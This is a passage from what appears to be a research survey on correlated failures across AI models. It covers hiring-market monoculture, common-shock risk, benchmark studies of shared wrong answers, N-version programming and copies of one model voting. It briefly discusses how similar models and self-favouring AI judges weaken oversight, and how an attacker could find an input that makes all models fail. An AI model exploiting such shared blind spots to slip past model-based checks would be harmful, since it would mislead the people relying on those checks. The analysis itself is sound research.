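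| | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method the other firm uses, but when both use it, each gets about $500 less than if both had used recruiters. The best candidate goes unhired in 12.7% of cases when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use separate recruiters. When the shared algorithm underrates the best candidate, neither firm has an independent assessment that could correct the error.

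The loss is small here, as it was in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss was about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing has no effect under Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model. With 15 candidates and errors of a certain shape, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

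Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* how large the loss can be, which the earlier paper had left open. For any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings, the total value of the hires when no firm wants to switch rankings is at least half the best achievable total.

Their proof compares the actual outcome with the best one. In the actual outcome, earlier firms may already have hired some of the candidates that a firm would have hired in the best one. If those candidates account for at least half of the best total, the actual total, which includes them, is at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from candidates who are still available. The firms could then expect to earn at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they would use in the best outcome. None of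 them wants to switch, so they must already be earning as much.

This guarantee requires that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no limit if a ranking can violate the second requirement arbitrarily. A shared flaw that consistently puts strong candidates below weak ones would violate it. The guarantee also covers only average results, so it doesn't limit the damage in the worst month.

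The theorem applies to firms that compete for the same scarce thing. Two shops that use the same customer service assistant take nothing from each other when it answers well, so only a weaker lesson applies to them. Each firm can make a sensible choice of model, and the outcome may still not be the best one for the group.

### One base model or four

The common-shock model allows a direct comparison of one base model with several. Suppose that each base model has a 0.1% chance of a shock each month, that a shock disables every deployment on that model, and that shocks to different models are independent. With one base model, all the deployments fail in one month in 1,000. With four base models, each supporting a quarter of the deployments, the number of models hit in a month follows a binomial distribution.

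If a catastrophe requires half of all deployments to fail, at least two of the four models must have a shock in the same month. There are six pairs of models, so the monthly chance is about 6 × 0.001², or 6 in a million. That is roughly once in 14,000 years, compared with once in 83 years for one model. If the failure of a fifth of the deployments is enough, a shock to any one of the four models will cause a catastrophe. The monthly chance is then 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 4 in 1,000, which is once in 21 years.

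The effect of adding models is not steady:

| Equal-sized models | At least half fail | At least a fifth fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6 in a million | 4 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 2 in 100 million | 15 in a million |

Splitting deployments evenly between two models doubles the risk of losing at least half of them, because either model's failure is enough. Adding models lowers the risk of a catastrophe only when no model serves a large enough share to cause one by itself. If one of four models serves 70% of deployments, the chance of losing at least half is still about 1 in 1,000.

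The average share of deployments that fails is 0.1% in every row, so the number of models doesn't affect expected harm if harm is proportional to the number of failures. If harm is instead proportional to the failed share raised to a power s, four models cause about 4^(1−s) times as much expected harm as one. That is about a quarter as much when s = 2 and twice as much when s = ½.

Harm grows faster than the number of failures when working systems can stand in for failed ones up to a point. If a quarter of a country's pharmacies lose their ordering systems, patients can go to the others, but if every pharmacy does, patients have nowhere to go. Harm grows more slowly than the number of failures when every system is necessary. If a shipment passes through four companies and stops when any one of their systems fails, it will stop four times as often with four different models as with one shared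 model.

The figure of 6 in a million is so low because it assumes the models fail independently, which they may not. If a tenth of each model's shocks struck all four models at once, the chance of losing half the deployments would be about 1 in 10,000. That is ten times lower than with one model, but it would be 167 times lower if the models were fully independent. Shared training data also weakens independence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* gives the example of a dataset that contains nobody from a rare group of qualified people. Every model trained on it may reject them, and training more models on the same data won't help.

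### The case for a shared model

The comparison above assumed that all the models are equally reliable. If one is much better than the rest, spreading deployments across several means running some of them on a worse model. Four independent models could each be about 13 times as prone to shocks as the best single model before they became more likely to lose half the deployments. But the average number of failures would then also be 13 times as high, which is a large increase to accept for protection against something that happens once in 83 years.

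Pooled testing can create such a difference. Suppose that a fixed number of testers can work on one model or divide their time among four, and that a model's shock probability is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. If the single model has a shock probability of 0.1%, each of the four has 0.4%. Using four models still makes losing half of all deployments at once about ten times less likely. But it makes losing a fifth of them 16 times as likely and quadruples the average number of failures. If four times the effort instead cut a model's shock probability by a factor of more than 13, one model would be the better choice even for avoiding the loss of half.

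A shared model also lets one repair reach every user, provided the failures arrive slowly enough for a repair to help.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough defence of shared algorithms. It discusses three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring, and concludes that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Manish Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 theorem.

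The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. With two firms, three candidates and random rankings, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one in three either way. They accept that the objection would be stronger if each firm took everyone above a fixed score, as in the example of the applicant to three lenders who wrongly reject 1% of good borrowers. But they expect lending to behave more like hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. This argument concerns fairness to individuals and is irrelevant to whether a thousand systems stop working on the same day. Their discussion is more relevant to shared faults where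 they mention that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other problems easier to detect and eliminate, because every outcome depends directly on one ranking.

The second objection is also mainly about individuals. It concerns people's control over their own prospects, including the worry that everyone will try to game a single test. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides, since under separate algorithms a candidate may prefer to game one firm's test. An attacker, however, has a clearer incentive to target a shared model, because a trick that works on it can work against all its users.

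The third objection, which they take more seriously, is that many algorithms together bring in more information than one. Several of their replies to it do bear on simultaneous failure:

- Separate algorithms often make the same errors because they learn from overlapping data, so real diversity offers less protection than models with independent errors suggest.
- Firms gain from finding good candidates whom their competitors' algorithm overlooks, which gives them a reason to seek separate information.
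- An ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one, can retain the information they hold. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people on average, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst.

An ensemble improves accuracy, but if every firm uses the same one, a faulty update to the software that combines the scores will affect them all. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that building an ensemble is always practical, since someone has to keep producing the separate judgements it combines.

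They mention the agricultural analogy, in which a single disease destroys an entire crop, and warn against drawing quick conclusions from it, but they do not model a shock of that kind. Their defence is therefore strongest for the everyday quality and fairness of decisions, and it leaves the risk of near-total failure largely unaddressed.

### Why firms pay too little attention to concentration

A firm that adopts a popular model makes a failure of that model worse for everyone else, without compensating them. Economists call this an externality. *Inefficient diversification* makes this point about banks, whose diversified portfolios can expose depositors to a greater risk that banks fail together.

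The gap between the loss a new firm bears and the total damage it adds depends on how fast damage grows with the number of failures. Suppose that when k deployments fail together, the total damage is $10 × k², divided equally among the firms that fail. If a shock makes all 500 users of a model fail, the damage is $2.5 million, or $5,000 per firm. With one more user, the total would be $10,010 higher. The newcomer would bear $5,010 of that increase, and the other 500 firms would each lose $10 more.

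With a 0.1% monthly chance of a shock, the newcomer adds about $10 a month to the group's expected losses but bears only $5 of that. If the model is worth $7 a month more to the newcomer than a little-used alternative, the newcomer will join, even though the group as a whole loses. More generally, if damage grows as k^s, a newcomer to a large group bears a fraction 1/s of the damage it adds, or a third when s = 3. If customers and other outsiders also suffer, the fraction is smaller.

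Even a firm that wanted to account for the risk it adds by using a shared model would have trouble doing so, because it rarely knows how many others use the same model. The provider does know, but it has little reason to limit that number because each new customer brings in more revenue. A long period without a major failure raises the risk further by attracting more users. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe a similar pattern in finance, where institutions take on too much risk when markets are calm, and the danger shows only in the crisis that follows.

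One remedy is to charge firms for adding to the concentration. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* proposes that banks whose results move closely with the rest of the sector should hold more capital, which would let each bank find the cheapest way to be different. An equivalent charge for the newcomer in the example would be $5 a month, the part of the added damage that falls on the other 500 firms.

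## Benchmark studies of models failing on the same question

Researchers can test dozens of models on thousands of questions within days, whereas no firm has centuries of monthly failure records. Their studies treat each question as the equivalent of one month in such records. Some models fail on a question while others succeed, and occasionally every model fails.

The questions usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key, and every model is graded on every question. The share of questions that one model misses is its marginal failure probability, p, and the share that all of them miss is the all-fail rate, β. If two models miss 20% and 30% of the questions independently, the expected β is 6%. A higher β is evidence that the models or the questions have something in common.

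Multiple-choice tests also show whether two models make the same mistake. If both miss a four-option question and choose at random among the three wrong answers, their answers match a third of the time.

### Shared mistakes in pairs of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong option in 42% of their joint errors on Hugging Face, compared with 13% for random choices, and in 60% on HELM, compared with 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

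On HELM, a shared developer raised the match rate by only 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised the rate by 7 points, a shared architecture by 8, and the same increase in accuracy by 5.

One pair of models on HELM, from Google and Writer, had no publicly stated link. Both models missed about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on this kind of question.

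Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, right or wrong, if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, κ is 0.42.

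Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with the other models in its band that came from different developers. On two broad sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, κ was higher in the more accurate bands. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Joint failures can become less common even as models become more similar. Two models with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures both fail on a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of questions. If p falls from 30% to 10% while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, joint failures drop from 15.3% of questions to 6.4%. But when one model fails, the chance that the other also fails rises from 51% to 64%, so the second model is a worse backup for the remaining errors.

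Choosing a different supplier has limited benefit under the same formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, and counted a joint failure when both models in a pair accepted a false one. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average event correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but joint failures fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 between same-family and different-family pairs, and joint failures rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

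A small loss of accuracy is enough to cancel the benefit of a lower correlation between models' errors. Two models that each err on 20% of claims, with an error correlation of 0.36, both fail on 9.8% of claims. If the correlation is 0.26 but each model errs on 23% of claims, both fail on 9.9%.

### Questions that defeat every model

Pairwise figures cannot determine how often all models fail on the same question, so Chen counted these cases directly. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models, answered 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

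Chen then fitted three models of dependence to the pairwise data and calculated the all-fail rate that each implies:

| Source of the figure | All 67 models wrong | Questions out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 5.2% | 17 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 2.1% | 7 |
| Full Gaussian copula | 2.3% | 8 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 9 |

The one-factor model used the average latent correlation of 0.78. The observed rate was 2.5 times the model's prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4, allowing for uncertainty in both rates). Reproducing the 17 failures would require a latent correlation of 0.89. The same mismatch between pairwise and tail dependence produced the correlation smile in credit markets.

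The full Gaussian copula gave each of the 2,211 pairs of models its own latent correlation, so unequal similarity between models cannot explain most of the gap. The estimated correlations were slightly inconsistent with one another, and correcting this lowered their average to 0.74, which may have made the remaining gap look somewhat larger. The Clayton copula had a tail dependence coefficient λ of 0.69 but still predicted only half the observed rate. A positive λ therefore did not solve the problem in real data, just as it did not for the thousand assistants.

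Chen concludes that some questions act as a common shock, causing all the models to fail at once. If about 3% of the questions did this, they would account for the ten or so failures beyond the Gaussian prediction. But Chen inferred the common shock from the poor fit of three copulas and did not identify a shared defect in the models. A different smooth distribution of difficulty might also fit the counts.

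Chen drew 60 random subsets of each size and compared the observed all-fail rate with the one-factor prediction. The ratio of observed to predicted rose steadily from 1 for two models to 2.5 for all 67. It must be 1 for two models because the copula is fitted to pairs. Since the subsets were random, a few unusual models are unlikely to explain the increase. But every subset also fails on the 17 questions that all 67 models failed, so the results for different sizes are not independent evidence.

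The all-fail rate limits how accurate a combination of models can be. A system that picks one of the 67 answers to each problem can be right at most 94.8% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so a combination could do better, but only if it selects the right model for each problem. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four automatic selection methods, and none achieved more than 9% of the possible gain.

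### The wrong kind of correlation

As with loan defaults, the Gaussian copula requires the latent correlation, which was 0.78 on MATH-500. Using the event correlation, which was only 0.53, is a common mistake that can make the copula look far worse than it is.

Entering 0.53 in the formula gives a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16%, or about half a question out of 330. The observed rate then appears to be 32 times the prediction instead of 2.5 times. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis made this mistake. On the programming problems described below, the two correlations were 0.27 and 0.51, and the mistake raised the ratio of observed to predicted rates from 3.1 to 17.

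### Code, science and the effect of guessing

Chen repeated the count on other tasks:

| Questions | Models | All wrong | 95% interval | Ratio to one-factor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 3.0–8.1% | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 2.3–7.3% | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 2.6–17.6% | 3.1 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0–3% | – |
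| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 6.2–22.0% | – |

The models' all-fail rate was slightly lower on the harder mathematics problems than on MATH-500. The ratio was higher, at 8.3, because the lower latent correlation of 0.69 reduced the predicted rate much more than the observed rate fell. With the correlation set to 0.78 for both sets, the ratio for the harder problems is 3.3, close to the MATH-500 figure.

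Chen ran the models' solutions to the programming problems against a median of 20 tests per problem. Like the mathematics questions, these problems required the models to produce an answer rather than pick one, but the two sets had nothing else in common. The full Gaussian copula again underestimated the observed rate, which was 1.7 times its prediction.

With the answer options shown, every science question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from the same questions and asked for written answers, all 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

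Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million. A large pool will therefore almost never fail together on a multiple-choice test, even if all its models lack the same knowledge. Most AI products write an answer or take an action without a list of options, so a β of zero on such a test is weak evidence that they won't fail together.

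The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of format, because 18 models are more likely to fail together than 52. But Chen had to leave out 51 questions for which at least one model gave no usable answer, and those tended to be harder. Including them might have raised the free-response figure.

### Several models as a check on one another

A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, but a majority vote was wrong on 15.7%, compared with 9.5% for the best single model. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which pushed the vote towards that option.

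Agreement between models may convince a doctor that an answer is safe. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk using 200 text-based radiology questions. The researchers formed four fixed groups of three models each and counted a synchronized failure when all three models in a group chose the same wrong option. When the models had no outside information, this happened on an average of 5.9% of questions. If three models each missed 20% of questions independently and chose at random among three wrong options, it would happen on about 0.1%.

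Synchronized failures still averaged 6.5% of questions when Wind and colleagues gave every model the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The highest rate, 9.0%, came from a group of three models from different developers (Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek). That group missed 26 of the 200 questions by majority vote, and on 18 of those all three models chose the same wrong option. With the passages, the group's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.0%, but its synchronized failures also rose, from 14 questions to 18. An increase of four questions could be chance, but the shared passages may also have led the three models to the same mistake.

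The failures were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models in the study chose an option that could have led to serious harm to a patient. On at least two questions, all 34 failed. The models' confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, was almost as high on dangerous answers as on correct ones. Without outside information, it averaged 88% for dangerous answers and 95% for correct ones.

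Similar problems arise when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would give the same ones. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged.

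One way to reduce shared failures is to choose models likely to make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou tried to do this without first testing the models on the task. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses have similar patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. To remove the effects of length and how often each character appears, they repeated the calculation with the contents of each response shuffled.

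Pairs of models that looked more different on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and differences in what the responses meant. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but weak, and its average weakened further, to −0.128 and −0.106, with two better methods of comparing meaning.

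Tieman and Markou also used the measure to select the 200 most diverse groups of five from the 501,942 possible groups. Under majority vote, these gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The number of questions on which all five members were wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100. Selecting for diversity seems to improve a majority vote more than it protects against all five members being wrong, although the 38 models may have been too alike to offer much choice.

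### Small counts, hard questions and faulty answer keys

Chen's main result rests on 17 questions that every model failed. If the true all-fail rate were 2.1%, the chance of 17 or more such questions in a set of 330 would be less than one in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for the excess on MATH-500. The programming result is less secure. The one-factor copula predicts between one and two joint failures among the 63 problems, and under that model five or more would occur about 2% of the time. The two sets of mathematics problems are also too similar to count as independent confirmations.

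If the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the models appear to share a mistake however different they are. Such a question looks the same in the statistics as a common shock. Answer-key errors in about 3% of MATH-500 questions could account for nearly all of the excess. Chen reduced this risk for the programming problems by keeping only the 63 of 140 whose published solution passed the tests.

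Graders can cause the same problem by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. Chen's first grader underestimated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points because it looked for the answer in the wrong place. Chen then regraded all the answers and regenerated those that had been cut off. Even so, the top score of 83.6% is surprisingly low for MATH-500, which Chen elsewhere groups with benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered. Chen also excluded the models' extended-reasoning versions, which might have solved some of the 17 problems.

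The free-response science result depends heavily on how answers are graded. Five language models judged each answer, and their majority vote gave 10 joint failures out of 79. That number falls to 3 if one favourable judge is enough to mark an answer correct, and rises to 19 if all five must judge it correct. The judges may share errors, so their agreement is limited evidence that the grades are right.

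Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and these contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. A faulty key therefore cannot explain all shared errors. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without a key these look the same as correct answers.

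The effect of question difficulty is harder to separate from the effect of model similarity. On a benchmark, the shared failure probability Q varies from question to question instead of from month to month, and a question with a high Q is a hard one. The one-factor Gaussian copula already allows for easy and hard questions, so Chen's excess shows that there were more extremely hard questions than the copula predicts. Adding twenty unsolvable problems to a test will raise β without changing any of the models. The all-fail rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the models, so a rate measured on competition mathematics cannot be applied to refund requests.

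*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. In one dataset, pooling all 15 models did not reduce these average errors at all, whereas pooling independent models would have cut them by a factor of almost four. The paper notes that similar training text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key would each produce this pattern.

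### The choice of baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tested how much the results of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues depend on their assumptions about independence. Both studies had adjusted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. The new analysis also adjusted for difficulty, using item response theory, an exam-scoring method in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

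Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. The two findings are compatible, because similarity can be about the same among easy questions as among hard ones while differences in difficulty still make all models succeed and fail together.

A second experiment showed how this adjustment can hide real dependence. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but their correlation reappeared as other developers' models were added. The same thing happened in a test on income data with 40 versions of one prediction method, which were bound to be alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of joint failure as independent failures, even one in which all models always fail together.

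Some similarity remained on Hugging Face after the adjustment. The models formed two clusters that corresponded to developers and model families, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain the clusters. For HELM, where most models come from large companies, the analysis could not determine whether the models are independent or the sample is too uniform to reveal their dependence.

An unsuitable baseline can also make dependence look stronger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But forecasters who face the same surprising event will all be wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always gave a probability of 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no information. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when they simulated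 a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job. Each firm interviewed its top quarter, and about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Good recruiters would also agree on many unsuitable applicants, so random ranking is too low a baseline.

Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement for each question from the other 36 models, so a mistake common to the whole population did not count as evidence that a particular pair was similar. That baseline helps to compare pairs but would hide a flaw that all the models share. Counting joint failures directly avoids this problem. The count of 17 on MATH-500 does not depend on any assumption about independence, though the ratio of 2.5 does.

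### From questions to months

Benchmarks give every model the same question, but deployed systems receive different questions at different times, so benchmarks cannot measure how often one question reaches many systems at once. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that an event causes every assistant to receive the same new question, and 5.2% of such questions make every assistant fail. The monthly chance that every assistant fails for this reason is then 0.1% × 5.2%, or about 5 in 100,000.

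Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the question is chosen at random. An attacker would look for a question that every model fails and send it to all of them. The share of questions that cause a joint failure then matters less than how easily the attacker can find one.

Wrong answers on a benchmark also differ in kind from serious incidents in deployment. A model that misses a fifth of a set of difficult problems may cause a serious incident in only 1% of months, and the dependence between ordinary wrong answers need not match the dependence between rare disasters. Benchmarks also leave out most of the prompts, tools and human checks that surround a model in use.

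These pools mostly contain different base models, so their results are more relevant to the value of adding a second model than to the risk of deploying one model a thousand times. Copies of a single model are likely to make more similar errors. In the main dataset of the study of numerical estimates, the errors of two single answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models.

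## Experiments on copies and fine-tuned versions of one model

A firm that runs all its systems on one base model can still vary them by rewriting the prompt, raising the temperature (which makes the model's word choices more random), or fine-tuning the model (training it further on the firm's own data). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recommends varying models, prompts and temperatures so that agents voting on an answer share fewer errors.

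Such a vote can meet the paper's target of 3.4 failures per million decisions only if the agents' errors are very nearly independent. Suppose each agent errs 1% of the time, and in a fraction ρ of cases all the agents share one outcome, right or wrong. Even if voting removed every other error, the shared errors would cause failures at a rate of ρ × 1%, so ρ could be at most 0.00034. The paper's formula for the highest tolerable correlation gives 0.9997 instead, because it subtracts the correct value from 1.

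### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the finished system takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs. The vote helps only if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this would have happened on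 127 tests if programs with these failure rates had failed independently.

If the programs failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million tests. This happened on 704 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Assuming independence therefore underestimates joint failures by a factor of 10 for two or more programs and by more than 1,500 for three or more.

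Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may even increase the proportion of remaining faults that are shared, because it catches individual slips more easily than misconceptions that many people hold.

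### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that joint failures can exceed the independent rate without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Pick two of these programs at random and give both the same random input X. Once the input is fixed, the two programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives

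P(one fails) = E[θ(X)],

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = E[θ(X)]² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term in the last expression is the value expected under independence. The excess over it is the variance of difficulty, so two programs fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard. θ has the same role here as the shared failure probability Q had for the thousand assistants, except that θ varies across inputs and Q varied across months.

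Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two equally likely conditions, one in which 40% of programs fail and one in which 60% do. The average failure rate is 50%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 25% of the time. The true figure is (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 26%, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the failure rate across the two conditions. The effect is much stronger when failures are rare and concentrated. If 99% of inputs each cause one program in a thousand to fail, and the other 1% each cause half of them to fail, a single program fails about 0.6% of the time. Two programs both fail about 0.25% of the time, which is about 70 times the independent rate.

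If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes the result more likely to be wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the vote's failure rate falls as the number of programs grows to seven, then rises.

A deliberately different method may have different weak points. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to this case. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the extra term becomes the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example above, suppose method B fails 60% of the time in the first condition and 40% in the second. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together 24% of the time, less than under independence. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes this theoretical possibility for systems with forced diversity.

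For a firm with one base model, the main question is whether a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning changes which inputs are hard, or only draws another answer with the same θ. The answer can't be derived from theory, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* warns that the crucial variance term is difficult to estimate.

### Several answers from the same model

When copies of one model sample their answers independently, θ(x) is the probability that a copy is wrong on input x. An overall error rate of 11% does not determine how often the copies fail together. If θ is 11% on every input, three copies are all wrong only 0.13% of the time. If the model is always wrong on 11% of inputs and always right on the rest, three copies are all wrong 11% of the time, so using three copies instead of one does not reduce the chance that every answer is wrong.

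In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found that a leading model was close to the second case. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which of two hinting conventions each player followed. When there was some evidence about a player, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and three copies were all wrong 9% of the time. If the copies' errors were independent, all three would be wrong 0.15% of the time.

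Beaumaster and Schrater convert such figures into an effective number of independent readers,

n_eff = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent readers. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and its three copies were all wrong 16% of the time, which makes them equivalent to 1.64 independent readers. Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its joint failures were more than half as frequent because most of its errors occurred in all three copies.

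Beaumaster and Schrater tried two changes, and neither made much difference. When they swapped the labels of the two conventions in the prompt, three copies were still worth only 1.08 to 1.51 readers, depending on the model. When they set Opus 5.5 to its maximum reasoning effort, it produced 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and three copies were worth 1.10 readers. In teams of different Claude models, all the members were wrong at once 7.5% of the time. This was less often than for the copies of Opus 5.5, even though the members of the mixed teams were less accurate on average.

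Most of the dependence came from players who were hard for any model to read. After adjusting for this difficulty, copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, but copies of GPT-5.4-mini failed together no more often than expected. Using a second model can remove only the dependence that is specific to the first model.

For numerical estimates, the limit on what copies can add has a simple form. If every pair of m equally accurate agents has errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth

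m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent agents, which approaches 1/ρ as m grows. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth 2.0. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for agents on one base model and notes that varied prompts cannot remove an error common to all of them. At the correlation of 0.91 between one model's answers in the study of numerical estimates, the ceiling is 1.1 agents.

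Prompts can make a larger difference when they give agents different jobs. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) assigned the roles of advocate, domain expert and sceptic to agents built on one model. The advocate's and the expert's errors had an event correlation of 0.86 over all the datasets. The sceptic's and the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.52 overall, but only 0.29 and 0.38 on two harder datasets. The system made only partial use of the sceptic's independence, because it took a majority vote before considering the sceptic's veto, and the other two agents could decide that vote.

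### Varying the model, the language and the prompt

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these choices in one experiment. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The prompts asked for a direct solution, step-by-step reasoning, or an unconventional approach. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then grouped the rest in threes or fives and took a majority vote on each test.

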